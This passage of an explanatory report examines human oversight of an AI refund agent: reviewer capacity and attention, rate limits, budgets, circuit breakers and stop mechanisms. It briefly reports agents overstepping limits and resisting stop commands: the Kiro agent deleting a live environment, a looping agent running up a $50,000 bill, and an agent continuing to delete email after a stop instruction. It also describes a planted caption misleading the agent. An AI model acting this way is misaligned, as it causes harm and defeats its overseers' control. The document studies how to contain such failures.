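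Pending store credit is a compromise that lets the shop review a refund after the customer has seen it but before they can spend it. This works only while the wait for review is under a day. With a two-day backlog, reviewers can still audit refunds but can no longer stop them.

### How many reviewers the shop needs

Reviewing 1,000 cases a day at 4 minutes each takes 4,000 minutes. Twelve reviewers with 6 working hours each, after breaks and meetings, have 4,320 minutes. Their load, the share of available time that the work takes up, is therefore 93%. If one reviewer is ill, the other eleven can handle only 990 cases a day, and the queue starts to grow.

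Suppose a model update makes the agent less confident and the share of referrals rises to 15%. The reviewers now get 1,500 cases a day and have time for 1,080. If they keep their current pace, 420 cases are left over each day, and after five days the backlog is 2,100 cases, almost two full days of work. They could instead finish every case by cutting the time per case to 2.9 minutes. To keep both the pace and the 93% load, the shop would need 18 reviewers.

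Reviewers under pressure have a reason to speed up, because a backlog shows up on any dashboard, while a rushed approval looks the same in the log as a careful one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems fail.

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the length of a queue to the wait:

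average number of cases waiting = average arrivals per minute × average wait in minutes

If the shop's 1,000 cases arrive over a six-hour working day, that is about 2.8 a minute. If a manager usually sees 50 cases waiting, the average wait is about 18 minutes. Little's law holds whatever order the reviewers work in, so reordering the queue can't shorten the average wait unless it also reduces how many cases are waiting. The law requires a stable queue. With 420 extra cases a day, the wait keeps growing and has no long-run average.

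Waits also rise sharply before the load reaches 100%. Cases arrive in bunches and some take longer than others. A reviewer with plenty of spare time catches up quickly after a busy spell, but a reviewer with hardly any is still catching up when the next one starts. The standard formulas for random arrivals and random review times averaging 4 minutes give these average waits before a review begins:

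| Load | One reviewer with a separate queue | Twelve reviewers sharing a queue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 16 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 93% | 50 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 98% | 3 hours 16 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 6 hours 36 minutes | 32 minutes |

For a single reviewer, the wait is 4 × load ÷ (1 − load), so it roughly doubles when spare capacity halves. Sharing a queue among twelve reviewers helps a great deal, because a long case ties up only one of them. If a specialist queue depends on one person, such as the only reviewer who can judge watches, that person needs much more spare capacity than the group does.

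These figures assume arrivals are steady through the day and someone is always working. Customers also write at night, and their cases wait until morning, so the shop's true averages would be longer. The formulas still give a good reason not to plan for a 98% load.

### Attention and rare errors

Reviewers can also miss things when they have enough time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about one in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

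Mackworth's signals vanished if nobody noticed them, while a refund stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction between vigilance experiments and screening work. Unlimited time to look doesn't solve the problem, though. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that people search far less accurately when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. In a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

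The study closest to real work, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), took place in a breast screening service at a US hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the radiologists' normal work, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the fourteen radiologists read the same 100 in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to people who expected to find some.

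The setting changed along with the rarity of cancer, and the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one. That is plausible, but a busy clinic also has interruptions that a laboratory doesn't. With only 50 cancers, the two miss rates are also imprecise.

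The causes matter because they point to different remedies. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from harmless items hardly changed. If this is right, teaching reviewers to recognise errors better won't be enough, because they already recognise errors when they expect them. The true shift is probably smaller, since the smaller studies reported the largest effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

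Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens, with a T on either 10% or 50% of them. A quarter of the screens were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. This was one online experiment with an extremely dull task, and it didn't manipulate mind wandering, so it can't settle the cause. But it makes rest breaks and varied work seem worth trying.

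### How far this applies to reviewing an agent

Miss rates from search experiments, in which people look for an object hidden in a picture, shouldn't go into a staffing plan for refund review, because no such experiment reproduces the reviewer's task. The reviewer reads a complaint, compares it with an order and judges whether the story makes sense, usually with the agent's recommendation on the same screen.

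The errors in the shop's queue may not be very rare, either. On the invented curve for its confidence threshold, the least certain fifth of requests contained 440 of the 600 errors, so 22% of referred cases were wrong, compared with 6% of all requests. A good threshold therefore makes the reviewers' task more like the laboratory session than the clinic. This advantage shrinks as the agent improves, and it doesn't help with rare dangers, such as an organised fraud that appears in one referred case in a thousand.

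Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. Most refund reviewers never find out, so the experiments may overstate the effect on them. The effect might even reverse. In experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they widened a category when it became rarer. A reviewer who rarely sees fraud might similarly start treating slightly odd but honest complaints as fraudulent. Judging a refund is arguably closer to sorting than to searching, so the shop should watch for wrongful refusals as well as missed errors.

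### Insurance claims at 1.2 seconds each

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal documents, that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the shop's 4 minutes a case, the same reviews would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for those two months.

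Cigna's PXDX system compared each procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. Former employees said it sent the mismatches to doctors, who signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took about ten seconds to submit 50. Each month the company gave its doctors a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

Cigna seems to have planned the batches rather than resorted to them because the queue was overloaded. More reviewers would not have helped, because nobody expected them to review the claims. Former executives said that a refusal with a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, often about as much as the claim, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. PXDX made it cheap to refuse those claims instead, still without checking them. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated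 that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. That is true, but for a patient with a $350 bill, the commit point that matters is the refusal to pay.

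The speed doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, and many may have been correct under the patients' plans. Appeals can't settle this, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. In a letter to the company, a congressional committee chair cited a different kind of refusal, of requests for approval before treatment. ProPublica reported that about 80% of those refusals were overturned. If 5% of the 300,000 patients had appealed and 80% had won, Cigna would have reversed 12,000 refusals and learned nothing about the 285,000 patients who didn't appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% can't simply be applied to all the patients.

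Two members of Cigna plans sued the company in California. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that Cigna had failed to give insurance claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others continue. In such a ruling, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support valid legal claims.

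Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI. A more specific Arizona law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, so a doctor can't sign 50 at once. The director must use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on somebody else's recommendation. Neither law sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per doctor, so regulators will still need timing records like Cigna's to find out whether the reviews are real.

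### A software company that doubled its output

Review can also become less thorough without anyone planning it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer roughly doubled, but only after ten months.

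The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

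The percentages and the growth in volume together imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer did no less work than before, still commenting on about three pull requests a month and approving twice as many without comment.

Changes that humans reviewed with comments also took longer. Before the increase, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge or closure. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes bypassed the human queue, not because the queue got faster.

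He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that developers did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These figures are decent evidence that quality didn't collapse, because developers would have undone the faulty changes if a third of the new ones had broken the product.

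The merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that the remaining reviews were good. Reviewers decide what gets merged, so the merge rate can stay high because the code is sound or because nobody is checking it. A change is reverted only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is easier than fixing the fault. The revert rate therefore misses undiscovered security holes and code that works but will be hard to change later. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the old reviews may never have caught many bugs. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and it covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

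*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Such agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so these contributors were already getting less review than others.

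*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those from humans. More comments may mean more careful review or just more problems to discuss. Comment counts can also mislead because they may include bot comments, which made up about half of the total at He and colleagues' company.

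### Limiting the load

The most direct remedy is to cap how much one person reviews, as US laboratories do for cervical smears. Under rules that followed a 1988 law, a technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and a second person must check at least a tenth of the smears the technician called normal. The law came after reports of laboratories where technicians rushed through far more slides.

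The shop could set its limit at 90 cases per reviewer per day, which is 6 hours at 4 minutes each. But a limit only helps if the shop also decides what to do with cases beyond that. Otherwise supervisors will press reviewers to ignore the limit, or the backlog will grow until someone approves it in bulk. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, setting targets for how many are reviewed and how thoroughly, and monitoring what people no longer look at. The shop could, for example, issue small refunds as pending credit when the queue is full and continue to hold large ones for review.

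A limit gives reviewers more time, but they may still miss errors that rarely occur. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the detection of rare targets, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. This suggests a use for seeded test cases, whose answers the organisation already knows. Incentives may help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found more of the rare targets when those earned a higher reward, though rarity still had the stronger effect. A scorecard that counts only cleared cases encourages reviewers to clear cases quickly rather than look for rare errors.

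### Ordering by expected harm

Reviewers who can't reach every case should start where each minute of review is likely to prevent the most harm. Multiplying the chance of error by the amount at stake, as in Chow's rule, gives an expected harm of $12 for a $400 refund at 97% confidence and $8 for a $40 refund at 80%. If the first takes ten minutes to check and the second takes two, reviewing the $40 refund prevents $4 of expected harm a minute and reviewing the $400 refund prevents only $1.20, assuming the reviewer would catch an error in either case.

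This ordering relies on the agent's confidence, so a case the agent gets wrong with high confidence goes to the back of the queue. A low-ranked case may also never reach the front if higher-ranked ones keep arriving. The shop can address both problems by setting a maximum wait for each case and letting reviewers take a few cases at random. It should also move up any case whose refund is about to become irreversible.

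### Hiding the recommendation and adding a second reviewer

Reviewers who see the agent's answer first may stop working out their own. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

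The shop could instead show the order, the complaint and the photograph, ask the reviewer to choose "pay", "refuse" or "ask the customer", and only then reveal what the agent proposed. If the two disagree, the reviewer looks again. The system should save both answers, because a reviewer who always switches to the agent's view adds very little. This takes longer than clicking "approve", and it doesn't suit every case, since a reviewer can't judge whether a command is safe without seeing it.

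A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. If each misses 30% of errors independently, both miss 9%. Reviewers share some blind spots, so the benefit will be smaller, but the mammogram experiment is encouraging because all six laboratory readers found nearly half of the cancers that the clinic had missed. The second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's answer. At the shop, double review of all 1,000 cases would take 8,000 minutes a day and at least 23 reviewers, so it makes sense only for the most harmful cases. Splitting the existing twelve reviewers into pairs would halve the time for each review, which might well cause them to miss more errors than the second review caught.

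### Letting an AI summarise the case

An AI summary could cut the time for each case from 4 minutes to 2. The twelve reviewers could then handle all 1,500 cases on the busier day using 69% of their capacity.

The summary can repeat the agent's mistake. If the agent accepts a planted caption like the one about a $400 goodwill payment, the same model may write "goodwill payment agreed by management" in its summary. A reviewer who would have been suspicious of the caption has no reason to doubt the summary.

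Whether summaries are worth this risk depends on what the shop would do without them. On the busier day, its reviewers leave 420 of the 1,500 cases (28%) unread. If those cases are a random selection, the shop misses about 28% of the errors even if the reviewers make no mistakes on the cases they read. Summaries that hide a smaller share of the errors would then be an improvement, provided the reviewers are otherwise just as accurate. If the reviewers read the most harmful cases first, the unread ones matter much less, so the summaries have to be much better to be worth the risk.

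To reduce the risk, the shop can have ordinary code fill in the amount, dates and earlier refunds from its own records, and use the model only to condense the customer's message. Each statement in the summary should link to the words or image it came from, and the reviewer should see the original photograph whenever the decision depends on it. The shop could also give the same cases to some reviewers with summaries and to others without, to find out how many errors the summaries hide.

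## Rate limits, budgets and circuit breakers

Suppose a faulty update makes the shop's agent go back through old orders and refund $100 on each, at a rate of 600 orders a minute. None of the refunds reaches the review queue, because only refunds above $100 need approval and the agent's 99% confidence in each one clears the 98% threshold for that amount. If a manager notices after 35 minutes, the agent will already have paid out $2.1 million.

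A limit of 20 refunds a minute would have kept the loss to $70,000. The limit is a control surface even though no person acts when it blocks the twenty-first refund, because it enforces the manager's earlier decision about how much the shop can afford to lose. It also gives people more time to step in. At that rate, the agent would need 17 and a half hours to lose $2.1 million, and somebody would probably check the account before then.

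### The maximum loss

The calculation behind these figures is simple:

maximum loss = actions per minute × minutes until stopped × loss per action

The approval rule caps the loss per action at $100, and the rate limit caps the number of actions per minute. The time until someone stops the agent is the hardest to guarantee, because it depends on people noticing the fault. The system should therefore alert a named person as soon as the limit starts blocking refunds. Otherwise the limit may hide the fault, since 20 refunds a minute can look like normal volume for a busy afternoon.

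A budget directly caps the amount the agent can spend. With a budget of $10,000 an hour, the faulty agent spends the whole amount in ten seconds and can't pay anything more until the next hour. The shop loses $10,000 if the manager notices within that hour, but $100,000 if nobody notices for ten hours overnight, so it might want a daily budget as well.

### Counting actions

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to count actions in a fixed window, such as a clock hour, and reset the count when the next window begins. But if the fault lasts from 1:40 to 2:15, the agent can spend one $10,000 budget before two o'clock and another just after, costing the shop $20,000 in 35 minutes.

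A sliding window avoids this. Before each refund, the program adds up what the agent has paid in the previous 60 minutes and refuses the refund if it would take the total above $10,000. The program has to store the time and amount of every recent payment, which is easy for a shop but harder for a service with millions of requests a minute. Such a service can store only the totals for the previous and current hours and use them to estimate the total for the last 60 minutes. A quarter of the way through an hour, for example, it adds three-quarters of the previous hour's total to the current hour's total.

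A token bucket allows short bursts but limits the long-run average. Here a token is a permit for one action, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model generates. The program adds tokens to the bucket at a steady refill rate until the bucket is full, and each action uses one up. When the bucket is empty, further actions have to wait or the program refuses them. Suppose the shop's bucket holds 10 tokens and gains one every three seconds, which is 20 a minute, and the program refuses any refund without a token:

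| Time | Tokens available | Refunds requested | Refunds paid | Tokens left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 seconds | 8 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 seconds | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The refill would add 17 tokens in the 51 seconds before the last row, but the bucket has room for only 10. In any period, the agent can pay at most 10 refunds from a full bucket, plus one for each token added during that period. That limit is 13 for the first nine seconds, which is how many refunds the agent paid. Over 35 minutes it is 710, so the worst case with this bucket is $71,000, slightly more than the simple formula gives.

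### Circuit breakers and staged rollout

A software circuit breaker cuts off calls to a service that keeps failing, much as an electrical one cuts the current when too much flows. For instance, if five payments in a row fail, the breaker opens and the program refuses further payments without contacting the bank. After a minute, it lets one trial payment through. If the trial succeeds, the breaker closes and payments resume. Otherwise, the breaker stays open for another minute.

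This design keeps retries from overwhelming a failing service, and automatic recovery suits that purpose. It would not stop the runaway refunds, because those payments all succeed. To catch them, the shop has to count signs of harm instead of technical failures. For example, the breaker could open when refunds exceed a tenth of the past hour's sales. A person should then have to close it, because a successful trial payment shows only that the bank's system is working.

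A staged rollout limits how many users a fault can reach. The shop could send 1% of requests to a new version of the agent, compare its refunds with the old version's, and then move to 10%, 50% and 100%. The new version handles 100 requests on the first day, so the shop loses $10,000 if it wrongly pays $100 on every one. This limit holds only if the new version can't act on cases outside the requests it receives. The update that went back through old orders would have bypassed the limit unless its credentials confined it to its own cases. A small first stage, like a short round of tests, can also miss a rare fault.

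### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

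Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a running count of shares to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In 2012 Knight added a feature that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the work.

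On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that Knight's customers had already received. The 212 customer orders it handled led to 4 million trades, almost 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back.

None of Knight's limits could stop the router. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. Senior staff saw them growing, but the monitoring tool didn't show the limit, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. If the limit had automatically blocked further orders and losses had stayed proportional to the position, Knight would have lost roughly $140,000. The block would probably have stopped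 some legitimate trades too, because the account held positions from several sources.

Knight also didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault almost immediately. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the router, so the technology team tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

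The staged rollout didn't help. Knight copied the new code to a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the trading programme that used it didn't start until 1 August, so all eight servers seem to have had their first real test on the same morning.

### Limits in financial markets

Knight was already legally required to have working limits. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, and most of it had been in force for a year before the failure. This market access rule requires automated checks that block an order if it would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also block orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates.

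Unfilled orders need to count towards these limits. If a firm with a $50 million limit has bought $45 million of shares and has another $4 million of unfilled orders, it should refuse a new $2 million order, because filling them all would bring its total to $51 million. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits that didn't count unfilled orders.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

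Exchanges also have circuit breakers, introduced after the crash of October 1987, that halt trading across the whole market. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the levels in force since 2013 are based on how far the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% stops it for the rest of the day. According to the SEC, the halts give people an opportunity to assess conditions, much as a rate limit gives the shop's manager time to find out what is wrong.

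Markets hit the triggers once in 1997 and four times in March 2020, as the Westlaw Journal's *2020 Hindsight* (2020) recounts. The World Federation of Exchanges studied the 2020 halts and, according to DerivSource, found that on average share returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. This is mildly encouraging, but the evidence comes from the exchanges' own trade body and covers a single crisis. Market-wide halts also wouldn't have stopped Knight, because they depend on the index and not on any one firm's orders.

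### What changes with agents

A limit on the number of requests works well for programs whose requests all do roughly the same thing. An agent's requests vary much more. One may look up a delivery date and the next may export every customer's address, so the shop needs to limit other quantities too.

| What the shop limits | Possible limit | What a count of requests could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
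| Money paid | $10,000 an hour | Larger refunds at the usual rate |
| Data read | 5 customer records per case | One query that returns the whole customer list |
| Deletions | None without a person's approval | One command that removes every order |
| Steps | 40 per case | A slow search that never reaches an answer |
| Running time | 2 minutes per case | One operation that never finishes |

The limits on steps and running time are the defaults in a sample program from CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026), a short guide for developers. The guide also recommends blocking repeated calls to a tool with the same arguments, but notes that this won't stop ten different useless searches.

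An agent may also start other agents. The security company Forcepoint warns that one simple request can lead to tens or hundreds of further operations, according to TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high*. If each agent has a 40-step limit, and one agent starts five others that each start five more, the 31 agents can take 1,240 steps in total. To prevent this, the system should deduct the steps an agent gives to others from that agent's own allowance.

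Copies of an agent also have to share a counter. If 50 copies each have a limit of 20 refunds a minute, the shop's real limit is 1,000 a minute. A shared counter can still fail when several copies read it at the same moment. If the hourly total is $9,950 and the budget is $10,000, all 50 copies may see room for a $40 refund and together pay out $2,000. The program can prevent this by checking the total and reserving the money in a single step that no other copy can interrupt.

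Retries also multiply across layers. If the agent, the tool it uses and the company's network software each try a failed call three times, one action can become 27 calls. The shop's unique payment numbers may not prevent a double refund, because an agent that misreads a slow response as a failure may write a new proposal, and badly designed software will give that proposal a new number. The control component should instead derive the number from the order and the item, so that a second proposal to refund the same lamp counts as a repeat.

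### Runaway costs in 2026

Most documented cases of agents exceeding sensible limits involve the cost of running the AI. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a case, described by the security firm Mandiant, in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions. At that rate, a $500 hourly budget would have stopped it in about 36 seconds.

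Limits inside the agent's program don't help if somebody steals its credentials. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who used stolen keys to make over 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim almost $1 million. The limit has to apply to the key, at the AI provider or at a gateway that every call passes through.

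A budget also has to block further spending once it runs out. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* describes a software executive whose account automatically bought another $1,000 of credit whenever the balance ran out. The balance determined how often the company charged his card but didn't cap his spending. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* relays a claim about an unnamed company that set no usage limits for its employees. Nobody has publicly confirmed that figure.

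Cloud providers have started to sell stricter controls. In *AWS re:Invent*, Goldstuck describes a gateway from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that gives each user, group or application a dollar budget and checks it before a request reaches the model. The pre-trade checks in the market access rule follow the same principle. Applying it to a language model is harder because nobody knows in advance how long a reply will be. To enforce a strict budget, a gateway has to reserve enough money for the longest reply allowed and then release whatever isn't spent.

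Budgets also depend on accurate meters. Toohey (2026), in *An AWS bug turned a 5-cent bill into $2.5 billion*, reports that a billing fault in July showed AWS customers enormous false charges, including one customer who normally paid about five cents a month. An automatic cut-off based on those totals would have shut down services that were working normally. A meter that reads too low or too late is more dangerous because the agent keeps spending, as Knight's router did while its monitoring tool lagged.

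### When a limit doesn't help

A rate limit doesn't help when a single action can do all the harm. In December 2025 AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that this caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon says the incident affected one cost-tracking service in one region, and it blames misconfigured access controls, not AI. On either account, a limit of one deletion an hour would not have prevented this. An agent should need a person's approval for an action like this, or have no permission to take it.

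Harm that builds up slowly can stay below a rate limit indefinitely. In *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, Jacobs relays another Financial Times report, about an attempt to match authors with product listings. The project ran 860% over budget, and nobody noticed for five months. It spent about $500 an hour on average, a hundredth of the accounting agent's rate, so an hourly limit strict enough to catch it might have interfered with ordinary work. A cap on total spending would have worked much better. The budget must have been about $190,000, which the project would have reached in 16 days at a steady rate.

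The shop could also lose money slowly. If the agent pays 50 wrong $40 refunds a day, the shop loses $730,000 a year while the agent stays well within all its limits. The random audit of automatic decisions should catch those errors.

Limits can also be too tight. If the shop grants half of its 10,000 daily refund requests, it pays out about $8,300 in an average hour. An hour 20% busier than average would use up the $10,000 hourly budget, and requests surely vary by more than that. A $25,000 budget would block fewer honest refunds but raise the maximum hourly loss to $25,000. The shop should look at its busiest legitimate hours before choosing between them.

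A fixed limit can become too tight as a business grows. After the 1987 crash, US markets set one trigger at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index. By 1996 the index had risen so far that 250 points was only 4.1%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*, and the SEC wanted the exchanges to loosen the trigger. The later triggers are percentages, so the equivalent fall in points rises with the market. The shop could set its refund budget as a share of recent sales.

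A shared limit also lets one person block everyone else. If a fraudster claims the full $10,000 in the first few minutes of an hour, honest customers have to wait until the next hour. Adding a smaller limit for each customer and address makes this harder.

The shop still has to decide what happens to honest customers when it reaches a limit, for example after a manufacturer recalls a popular kettle. It could issue pending store credit until a manager has looked at the alert and decided whether to raise the limit. The agent must not be able to raise the limit. If the manager raises it every time customers complain, it will eventually be too high to stop a fault like the one that cost $2.1 million.

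## Override and stop mechanisms

When the shop's agent uses up its hourly refund budget, the manager gets an alert. The cause may be one bad refund or hundreds. The manager can override a single decision, pause the agent, have staff take over its work, or stop the agent altogether.

### Four ways to intervene

| Act | Example at the shop | What the agent does meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override | A reviewer pays a refund that the agent refused | Carries on with other cases |
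| Pause | The manager holds all refunds while looking into the alert | Keeps its place and waits |
| Takeover | Staff answer the customers themselves | Stands by, or only drafts replies |
| Stop | The manager shuts the agent down | Nothing, until somebody restarts it |

Whether to override a decision or stop the agent depends on how many cases the fault affects. If the agent has misread the warranty on a kettle, overriding one refusal helps one customer, but the next kettle owner gets the same refusal. If a single odd photograph misled it, stopping the agent makes thousands of people wait because of a $40 mistake. A pause makes sense while nobody knows how widespread the fault is, because it causes little disruption and leaves the other options open.

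Taking over from an agent is difficult. The shop's twelve reviewers can handle about 1,080 requests a day, barely a tenth of the agent's work, and they start without knowing what the agent has told each customer. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a similar difficulty in a driving simulator. Even with no emergency, drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control after a request. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels about 770 metres in 25.7 seconds.

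### Undo, process termination and the emergency stop

Undo in a word processor overrides an action after it has happened. It works because the program saved what it needs to restore the text. A shop can't use the same method to recover cash it has already paid out.

On Unix and Linux computers, an administrator can send a program a signal called SIGTERM to ask it to save its work and exit, but the program can ignore the request. Another signal, SIGKILL, makes the operating system end the program at once. The program can't block SIGKILL, though it may leave a half-written file behind. Administrators commonly send SIGTERM first and follow it with SIGKILL if the program is still running after, say, 30 seconds.

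Engineers make similar distinctions for machines. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | What happens to the machine | Nearest equivalent for the shop's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Block all actions and revoke credentials immediately, even in the middle of a case |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | Complete or roll back the current refund, accept no more, then revoke credentials |
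| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | Hold new proposals, but keep the agent's state and credentials |

Cutting the power isn't always the safest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade may keep spinning without power, while a powered motor can brake it. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load when the current stops. An emergency stop must still end with the power off, so it has to be category 0 or 1. Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, resetting the button must not restart the machine. Someone has to start it with a separate, deliberate action.

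How to stop an agent depends partly on what went wrong. ETN, a Finnish electronics news site, reports that the security company Check Point recommends an immediate, automatic stop when an attacker has taken over an agent, because people can't react fast enough. Letting a hijacked agent finish its current case would give the attacker one more action. Check Point says a more common problem is an agent that pursues its task too stubbornly. In that case, it recommends blocking the dangerous action and offering the agent a safe alternative. In its own laboratory tests, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished almost as many tasks as they did with no protection. Check Point sells security products and hasn't shown the same result in commercial use.

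Typing "stop" into an agent's chat window is weaker than any of the three categories, because the model has to read the word and act on it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, said that an agent running on her home computer had begun deleting her email and continued after she sent a stop instruction from her phone. She ran to the computer and ended the program. Like SIGKILL, which a program cannot block or ignore, a reliable stop must work whatever the model does.

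### How often people override, and which cases

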